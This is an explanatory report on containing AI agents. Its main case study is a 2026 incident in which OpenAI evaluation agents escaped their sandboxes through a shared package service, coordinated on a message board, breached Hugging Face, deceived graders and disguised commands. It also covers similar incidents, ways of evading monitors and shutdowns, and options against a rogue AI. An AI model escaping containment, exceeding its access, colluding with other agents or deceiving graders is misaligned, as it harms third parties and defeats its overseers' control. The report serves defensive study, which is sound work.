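Approval can fail even if the model doesn't try to persuade anyone. Suppose the company's agents send a reviewer 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 14 seconds for each. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, one will arrive about every 50 working days, and by then the reviewer will be in the habit of clicking "approve". Nichols and colleagues think agents will probably break a number of security assumptions, including the assumption that a human makes the critical decisions.

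The company can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for actions that are harmful or hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the examples of deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. It also says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is needed. If only 20 actions a day need approval, the reviewer has 24 minutes for each. The other 1,980 go ahead without review, so they have to be safe in combination as well as individually. For example, an agent allowed to make payments of up to $1,000 each without approval could make 50 payments of $900, so the company also needs to limit the total.

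The agent should also not have to judge whether it has approval. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission. The company can avoid this problem by having each approval release a single-use credential for one specified action. Without that credential, the action fails even if the agent believes it has approval.

A reviewer with plenty of time may still not understand the request. If they cannot follow the model's code, they can check that it passes its tests and concerns the right task, but not whether it contains a hidden flaw. A second reviewer with the same limitation adds little. The Directorate suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having people approve them as well when the stakes are high. Other agents may be able to follow the code, but they should not be copies of the model that wrote it. If nobody the company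 trusts can judge the code, the reviewer can at least refuse any change the company could not undo.

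## Layered defences, and how they failed together in 2026

Every safeguard described so far can fail, so security engineers rarely rely on a single one. Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards so that one failure does not lead to harm. For example, the company with the research model might run it in a sandbox, block the sandbox's internet access, and use a monitoring system that stops the model if it tries to get out, so that the model has to defeat all three.

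Layered defences work well only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that defeats several safeguards at once. If the same administrator password controls the sandbox, the network block and the monitoring system, a model that gets the password defeats all three.

### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose each of the three safeguards fails once in 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the safeguard has to work. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

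1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000.

Nuclear engineers distrust such figures, because a reactor's backup pumps may share a design, a room or a maintenance crew. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling shared causes to a US reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which divides the probability Q that a component fails into an independent part and a shared part:

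Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

Here β, the Greek letter beta, is the fraction of failures whose cause disables every component in the group. If β is 5%, the probability that all three safeguards fail is

(0.95 × 0.01)³ + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000.

This is 500 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth safeguard exposed to that cause would leave the result at about 1 in 2,000, whereas halving β would halve it. A developer in this position gains more by removing what the safeguards have in common than by adding a similar one.

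The beta factor model is crude. It treats each failure as affecting either one component or the whole group, as a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, explains. Nuclear plants now mostly use finer models that also count failures of part of the group. If 95% of failures disable one safeguard, 3% disable two and 2% disable all three, the NRC's formula gives a chance of about 1 in 4,900 that all three fail. The NRC still considers the beta factor useful where engineers know little about shared causes. This applies to AI developers, who have nothing like the nuclear industry's long records of equipment failure. The 5% used here is only an illustration.

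Using different kinds of equipment reduces β, but equipment that looks different can still share a weakness. The Sequoyah nuclear plant had some pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by turbines, so that one problem would not stop both. In 1998 both kinds failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. The NRC also warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. Similarly, two sandbox products from different companies may depend on the same operating system kernel.

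### Many attempts by an attacker that learns

A probability of 1 in 2,000 sounds small, but an AI system can make many attempts. If it makes 1,000 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

With fully independent safeguards, the figure would be about 0.1%.

Even 39% understates the risk, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from one attempt to the next. Suppose the system has 2,000 components, and a flaw in one of them would defeat all the safeguards. An attacker who tests components at random, and forgets the results, has a 39% chance of finding the flaw in 1,000 tests. An attacker who keeps notes never tests a component twice, which raises the chance to 50%. If the attacker also works out that only 40 components connect to all three safeguards, 40 tests are enough to find the flaw. The attacker can then use the flaw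 again and tell others about it.

Engineers estimate β from accidental equipment failures, so the measured value is at best a lower limit when an adversary searches for the shared flaw.

### Turchin's four levels of confinement

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, applied the nuclear approach to AI. The "treacherous turn" of the title is the moment when an AI system decides to work against its owners. Turchin collected more than 50 proposed safeguards and arranged them in four levels:

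- The developer designs the AI system to fail safely.
- The developer limits its abilities, prevents it from improving itself, and installs circuit breakers that stop it at the first sign of a treacherous turn. In a reactor, neutron detectors similarly trigger rods that absorb neutrons.
- Barriers isolate the system from the outside world, as a concrete structure surrounds a reactor.
- If the system escapes, people use remote measures to stop it.

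Turchin puts much of his hope in the second level. He argues that a system cannot hide its thoughts before it decides to hide them, so there should be a brief period when its intention is visible. He concludes that many independent safeguards could give a fairly high probability of containing a human-level AI system, but may not contain a superintelligence. Their proper use is therefore to prevent anyone from creating a superintelligence by accident.

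He also recommends using a very capable system as rarely as possible. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a developer who asks 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. This rule is sensible for an oracle that answers a few important questions, but it does not fit the way developers use AI agents. At the same rate, 20,000 agent runs would have an 86% chance of causing at least one disaster.

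Turchin's argument depends largely on the safeguards being independent. Fifty safeguards that run on the same computers under the same administrators are not independent. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how a few shared weaknesses can defeat many safeguards.

### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent had to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves a break-in worked. The main models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may have no solution.

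To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its commercial products. The agents also ran without the standard instructions that encourage models to stay within bounds and without the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct but was not running them on these evaluations.

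OpenAI was therefore relying mainly on isolation. Each run had its own container, with no direct connection to the internet. But the agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service, which could connect to the internet to fetch them. In its technical report, OpenAI says many runs logged in to this service with the same credential.

### Two months of warnings

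The trouble began in training, well before the July evaluations. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to break into the package service, failed, and left a file there. On May 12, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this, replied to them and added their own.

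The agents could use this message board without exploiting a software flaw, because OpenAI had already given them permission to write to the service. It was the kind of channel Lampson described, in which confined programs communicate through a shared resource. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
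| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the package service |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop |
| July 4 | Heavy agent activity makes the package service crash |
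| July 5–6 | Responders find the unauthorized administrator account, rebuild the service and close the known weaknesses |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
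| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its part |

The detection software worked on June 27, when it raised the alert. The responders understood much of what they saw, including that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The failure was in the decision that followed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

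The repairs of July 5 and 6 removed the shared credential from new runs and, as a side effect, erased the message board. They did not change the research model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available. The company later found that serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model. Agents found another way to the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming.

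### The intrusion and its discovery

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. They found 14 working credentials that other people had exposed in a public dataset, then used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to extend their access. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters of machines.

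Neither company knew at first that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that their own agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

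By then, agents had also taken administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Some of them ran on a different internal model and found secret keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or its products.

### What the independent investigators found

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the new message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

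The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not discourage an agent that already has them and wants to deceive the scorer.

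Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as any other task.

The message board also weakened whatever restraint the agents had learned in training. One agent recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as authorization. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But their refusals could not protect Hugging Face while other agents continued, each able to use anything another had discovered.

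Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. These findings may concern different records, but in both, agents worked against the evidence a developer would use to judge them.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also had so much text to analyse that they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Their account is still the best check on OpenAI's own, because they read over a thousand transcripts and OpenAI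 did not choose their conclusions.

### One shared service and one shared assumption

On paper, OpenAI had several layers of defence. The table groups them by what they had in common.

| Safeguard | How it failed | What it shared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Separate containers | Agents exchanged messages | The package service |
| No internet access | Agents sent requests through the service | The package service |
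| Limited permissions | Agents obtained administrator access, at first through the common credential | The package service |
| Filters, instructions and automatic review | OpenAI had not applied them to the evaluation | Reliance on the isolation |
| Monitors of written reasoning | OpenAI was not running them on the evaluation | Reliance on the isolation |
| Security alerts | Staff let the run continue on June 27 | Apparently, the same reliance |

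In this case, the package service gave the agents a way past the containers, the network restriction and the permissions, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have understated the chance of all three failing. The assumption that the isolation would hold was also a common cause of failure, because it made the lack of filters and monitors seem acceptable and may have made the alert seem less urgent.

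OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This supports Turchin's idea of a period when a system's intentions are visible, although OpenAI reached its conclusion after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. The company's plan calls for several independent safeguards for each security objective, including two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work.

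### Tests that were connected to the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure led other developers to check their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that the incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organization. The earliest incident took place in April (Willison, 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*), about three months before the review. Anthropic later investigated a fourth incident with a similar cause.

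The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, all working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice target. Their environment had an open internet connection, so they did not have to break out of it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests.

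This one mistake defeated two safeguards. It removed the network barrier and made Claude's instructions about internet access false, so a model willing to attack only practice targets might attack a real company. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* concludes that instructions cannot make up for weaknesses in the infrastructure, because the instructions described a different boundary from the one the technology enforced.

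Irregular also worked with OpenAI. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI acknowledged other incidents involving Irregular and AISI, and described them as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. A testing firm that serves several developers could be a common cause of failure across the industry, like the packing in Sequoyah's pumps. A configuration error at the firm can affect all its clients, even though each may see the firm's testing as an independent check on its own work.

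Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases between July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left test environments and reached outside systems. He also reports that agents in a separate AISI study took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. His account is secondhand, and the figure is a poor measure of severity because "unauthorized action" can cover anything from a stray request to a break-in.

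### Disclosures from September to November

On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. In security work, an "incident" may be an alert that turns out to be harmless, so this number does not mean there were tens of thousands of attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

In October, Trajectory Labs, a research company rather than the model's developer, gave agents the impossible task of obtaining official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the organization that runs the benchmark named in the task. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognized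 the switch and got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

In early November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that another internal OpenAI model looked for other ways to reach the internet after the approved connection in its sandbox stopped working. A different model tried to mislead AI graders with fake notes.

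On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices. According to andreyex.ru's *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI*, the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing at least 80 times and that the affected systems included government ones. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it investigated the Hugging Face incident and strengthened its protections.

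Two days later, OpenAI disclosed an incident in which an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspected the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but was not certain. A stronger sandbox would not necessarily help in such a case, because an email agent has to be able to send email.

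### Ordinary engineering failure or a new kind of threat

Many security professionals think that the attack on Hugging Face revealed nothing new about security. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, told TechTarget that he saw "a sandbox with a hole" and a system that apparently nobody was monitoring. He disagreed that the incident challenged traditional assumptions about sandboxes. In the same article, the security consultant Jen Waltz said that AI had carried out old kinds of attack faster than people could notice or stop them.

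Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, makes the most detailed case for this view. Horatau, a security engineer, points out that web browser designers already assume an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they limit the damage in advance. OpenAI instead let every agent reach a shared component with internet access. Horatau also argues that the agents' achievements do not reflect their ability alone, because the environment supplied the means of communication, the shared credential and the leftover keys.

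OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its technical report says that basic practices such as least privilege and isolation remain vital, and that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". But OpenAI argues that the threat model has changed, and that defenders should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that limited attention and poor coordination will slow it down. Agents can try many routes at once and build on each other's discoveries.

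Others take the incident even more seriously. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as a significant loss of control and pointed out that the agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

The engineering view explains how the incidents began. The shared credential, the connected package service and the response to the June alert would also have been mistakes if the attacker inside the network had been human. It also explains Anthropic's cases, in which the models used a connection that people had left open by mistake. The idea of a changed threat model adds little to the explanation of those cases.

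The model's capability explains much more about what followed at OpenAI. Ordinary test software does not discover several unknown flaws, get around a repair within about a day, or recruit 700 copies of itself for an attack. A company with the same careless network and a much weaker model might have had a message board and a crashed server, but the model probably would not have broken into another company.

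Both sides also have reasons to prefer their own account. Security firms sell the practices that the engineering view recommends, and a developer looks less negligent if the threat was new. OpenAI described the incident in August as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and persistent models. That description has become less convincing since October, when Trajectory Labs gave persistent agents an impossible task and saw attempts to break into a real website.

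### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A developer could run older models in a copy of the flawed environment, with the outside world simulated. If a model from 2025 also escaped and attacked other systems, the environment would be the main explanation. If only the newest models did, their ability would matter more. Giving skilled human testers the same access would show whether the agents achieved something unusual or only worked faster and more cheaply.

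The opposite experiment would put the newest models in a well-built environment, with no shared service, a separate credential for each run, and staff who respond to alerts. If the models stayed inside through months of determined testing, that would strongly support the engineering view. The models' success on AISI's Zero Energy range does not show whether they could escape such an environment, because nobody was defending that network.

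OpenAI reported that, in tests after the incident, the standard instructions and software from its commercial products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This favours the engineering view, because OpenAI already had these safeguards and had not applied them. But a lower rate may not be enough when agents share what they find. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained, and one agent can open a route for all the others.

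The causes inside the models are harder to establish. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Developers can repair broken training tasks if those were the main cause, but the misbehaviour will be much harder to remove if it comes from persistence and teamwork in general, because developers want those qualities.

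OpenAI could also publish more about the model that looked for another connection when its approved one failed. Kovacs describes attempts to reach the internet after one part of the sandbox had stopped working, the situation defence in depth is meant to handle. A full record of which barriers the model tested, and which stopped it, would show whether the remaining layers were independent.

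## Detection, shutdown and recovery

After failures like OpenAI's, a security team needs a plan for an intruder who is already inside. Under the principle known as "assume breach", engineers design the system assuming that someone will get past the outer defences, and they prepare to limit the damage.

Responders then work through a cycle of detecting the intruder, containing it so that the damage stops spreading, removing it, restoring the affected systems, and learning how it got in. NIST's guidance on incident response has nearly the same stages, and Gruetzemacher adapts them to AI systems that escape human control.

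Dwell time is how long an intruder is inside a network before anyone discovers it. The blast radius is everything the intruder can reach or damage from its entry point. Suppose an intruder takes over two machines a day in a network of 500, so that after a dwell time of 30 days it holds 60. Dividing the network into separate groups of ten machines would have limited the intruder to at most ten. Even in the undivided network, it would have held only four if the company had found it after two days.

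The cycle of detection, shutdown and recovery depends on an intruder leaving traces, responders acting fast enough, the shutdown working, and the organization being able to repair the loss. These conditions have usually held for human intruders, but they may not hold for a very capable AI system.

### Whether the intruder leaves traces

OpenAI's agents left many traces. The earliest known file they wrote to the package service dates from April 20, three months before the company connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. An internal team noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about it or understand its importance. The information existed but did not reach the people who needed it, so more logging would not have fixed the problem.

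Hugging Face did better with less information. The Record reports that it had already contained the attack by the time it disclosed it.

The agents also made detection easier by writing down what they were doing. OpenAI found that their written reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the automatic graders, and found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. A more capable model might plan without writing the plan down, or learn which actions set off alarms and avoid them.

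OpenAI is therefore adding tripwires based on deception. A common kind is a fake password that no legitimate program needs, so any attempt to use it reveals an intruder. This also works against skilled attackers, as long as they cannot tell the fake password from a real one.

### Whether responders are fast enough

A security tool at OpenAI raised an alert at 12:03 on July 19, while there was still much to protect, but agents kept extending their access for almost five hours. By 14:43, they had read 956 secrets from a protected store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. At 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account. Responders began removing such accounts in the first hours of July 20.

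OpenAI has since set a target for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the decision of June 27, when the on-call staff let a suspicious run continue.

An hour may still be too long. In the attack on Hugging Face, an agent posted production credentials on the message board 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak of information from a production server. From then on, stopping the agent that found the credentials would not have stopped the other agents from using them.

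Automatic shutdown would be faster. OpenAI is working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers an alert, and its August account of the incident describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the end goal. The difficulty is false alarms. If a monitor checks 100,000 runs a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, automatic shutdown will stop 100 harmless runs a day. The developer will then be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which would let more real attacks through.

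One solution is to make it easy to resume after a stop. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. A developer that can pause a run and resume it an hour later can tolerate many false alarms. However, he recommends circuit breakers mainly for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow. Against an AI system that deliberately resists control, he favours a planned series of increasingly drastic measures, because such a system will adapt to each one. For example, it might learn the threshold that triggers a circuit breaker and stay just below it.

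### What a shutdown has to reach

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The two often run on different computers, so stopping the harness on one machine leaves the model available to other machines. Responders can intervene at several levels.

| Level | What responders do | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Stop the running program | They have found every copy, and nothing restarts it |
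| Credentials | Cancel the agent's keys and passwords | They know all of them, every service checks for cancellation, and the agent cannot make new ones |
| Cluster | Disconnect or switch off a group of machines | They still control the cluster, and no copy is running elsewhere |
| Data centre | Cut the main and backup power | Someone has the authority to do it, other users can bear the loss, and no copy is running elsewhere |

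Stopping a process is the quickest option and the easiest to undo. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that the UK's NCSC considers this not enough on its own. In its August guidance, the NCSC says emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models. In November, the security company CrowdStrike released a tool that ends an agent's process, prevents it from restarting and blocks its access to the company network.

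Cancelling credentials failed at OpenAI because agents had found a signing key that the package service used to recognize genuine administrators. With that key they could keep making new administrator credentials, so responders had to replace the key as well as cancel the credentials. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages.

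The agents had administrator access to the cluster. Responders cannot rely on a shutdown command that an intruder can override, so they need a separate management network or a physical switch that the cluster's software cannot control. OpenAI rebuilt the whole cluster.

Even with full control, responders have to find every copy. OpenAI said it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by July 23, then found another version still running on July 29. OpenAI had put that version there, and apparently nobody was trying to hide it. Copies that an AI system had hidden on other people's computers would be much harder to find.

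Cutting the power stops a model of any ability, but only in the buildings where responders cut it. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) points out that AI systems run in many data centres with robust backup systems, so no single switch can shut them down. A power cut also erases the computers' working memory, which may contain evidence of what the intruder was doing.

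The higher levels also harm more bystanders. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that businesses could lose essential workflows if a model suddenly became unavailable. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks who should be allowed to decide to shut down an AI that a company uses inside another company's software. If the companies have to settle this during an emergency, the response will take longer.

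US lawmakers proposed the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to halt them. In September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate shutdown bill. Even a switch that developers built and tested because the law required it could not reach copies outside their control.

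An older idea would not require finding the copies. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a proposal for AI chips that need a licence, which a regulator might have to renew periodically. A runaway model would stop when the licence expired, wherever it was running. Chips already in use would not have this feature, and attackers could try to disable other people's chips by taking over the licensing system.

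Shutdown at any level stops only future actions. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so staff have to check each process the agent started.

Organizations can find some of these problems in advance. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which staff tell agents to stop, then check that the agents have lost access and stopped all activity. The drill should include agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. It is more important to check that agents have lost access than that they obeyed, since a model that recognizes a drill might obey only during drills.

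### Using AI to watch AI

People cannot read alerts as fast as software produces them, so developers use AI for defence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them. OpenAI is connecting some alerts to limited automatic responses, but people still make the most consequential decisions.

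Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs five minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 833 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 104 people. If an AI system passes on only the 200 most suspicious alerts, two people can read nearly all of them in a day.

The company then depends on the AI system's judgement about the other 9,800. Suppose it wrongly dismisses 5% of real warnings. An intrusion that causes four alerts would escape notice only about once in 160,000 times if the mistakes were independent. But an intruder who knows how to make one alert look harmless can probably do the same with all four. If the intruder is a copy of the model that sorts the alerts, it may be especially good at this.

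Using a different model for sorting would help, as would having people check a random sample of the dismissed alerts. The company also needs a way to work without the sorting system. If it has to shut down a whole family of models during an emergency, and one of them sorts its alerts, the staff will have to deal with all 10,000 alerts while also handling the emergency.

Automatic responses also depend on correct detection. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga, commenting on CrowdStrike's tool in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, thinks that knowing which agent to stop in time is harder than stopping it.

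### When an AI system has spread beyond its developer

If a model escapes to computers around the world, its developer's shutdown procedures no longer cover it. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies have no common framework for this kind of emergency, no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommend agreed definitions, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and possibly mandatory incident reporting. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

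*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of an exercise in which participants played the US president's security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, so they needed to identify the attacker quickly. Even with access to its own records, OpenAI took 23 days from the June alert to find its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. Many participants also thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as widely as in the exercise.

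*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic options the United States might use, quickly and alone, against an AI system that had spread worldwide and posed an imminent catastrophic threat.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, which sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land would therefore take

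15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its central servers, and nine have their headquarters in US territory. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Disrupting traffic routing would require controlling nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables could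 disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Any successful shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and the responders' own communications.

The last option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. Some would spread and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this relatively more likely to work, partly because defenders could give the tools whole data centres to run on. But the tools do not exist yet, and a tool independent enough to defeat a rogue AI system might also escape human control.

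Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective in such a crisis, so governments should focus on preventing one and planning for it with other countries. His study is preliminary and covers only the most extreme case. It leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which could work much better if responders acted before the system had spread.

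Containing an AI system is also different from removing it. Gruetzemacher warns that it could leave dormant copies on many devices and become active again when people restored the network. Suppose 1,000 copies exist and each makes another copy every day. If defenders delete 99% of them, ten remain, and a week later there are

10 × 2⁷ = 1,280.

A powerful model needs specialized chips, which would slow the spread of its copies and might reveal them. But deleting nearly all the copies would gain defenders only a week unless they used that time to find the rest.

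### Harm that nobody can repair

Some losses remain even after responders have removed the intruder. A backup can restore a system's availability, and a clean copy can restore its integrity, but nothing restores confidentiality once an outsider has a secret. A company can make a stolen password useless by replacing it, but it has no similar way to stop stolen model weights from working.

Restoring a system can restore the cause of the problem. OpenAI's repairs in early July did not change the research model, and its agents soon escaped again. Later that month, the company stopped training and running that model and others derived from it. If the intruder is a model, removing it includes dealing with what it has learned.

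Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. People can plan a response only to the first kind, so they need to prevent the second. An irreversible catastrophe would also end the incident response cycle, because the cycle's last step requires people who can still learn from the failure and act on the lesson.

Most fields of engineering improved by studying failures. A plane crash is irreversible for the passengers, but investigators can examine the wreckage and make other planes safer. Suppose AI developers need ten serious incidents to learn how to prevent them, and each has a 2% chance of causing irreversible loss of control. The probability of at least one such loss along the way is

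1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

If they need 50 incidents, it is 64%. The 2% is invented, and it would probably rise as AI systems became more capable.

The opposing view is that developers will learn the necessary lessons from partial failures in time, because systems that can barely escape will come before systems that can escape easily, and their clumsy attempts will reveal what to fix. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and responded by pausing some training, extending its monitoring and giving responders clearer authority to stop a run. California's governor also responded, ordering experts in September 2026 to study kill switches, about two years after he vetoed a bill requiring them.

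However, in the same incident, OpenAI had two months of warnings but made its major changes only after its agents had attacked another company. A system that deliberately resists control might also avoid small failures, because it could predict that a clumsy attempt would lead to stronger safeguards. Developers would then learn mostly from less capable or less patient systems.

Partial failures are good evidence of weaknesses that a more capable system would also exploit, such as a shared credential or an ignored alert, but they reveal much less about methods that only a more capable system could use. Developers can learn from tests instead of waiting for accidents. OpenAI is working towards having its own models continuously attack its research network, so that some failures happen in tests where people are ready to stop them.

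## Estimating the likelihood and severity of harm

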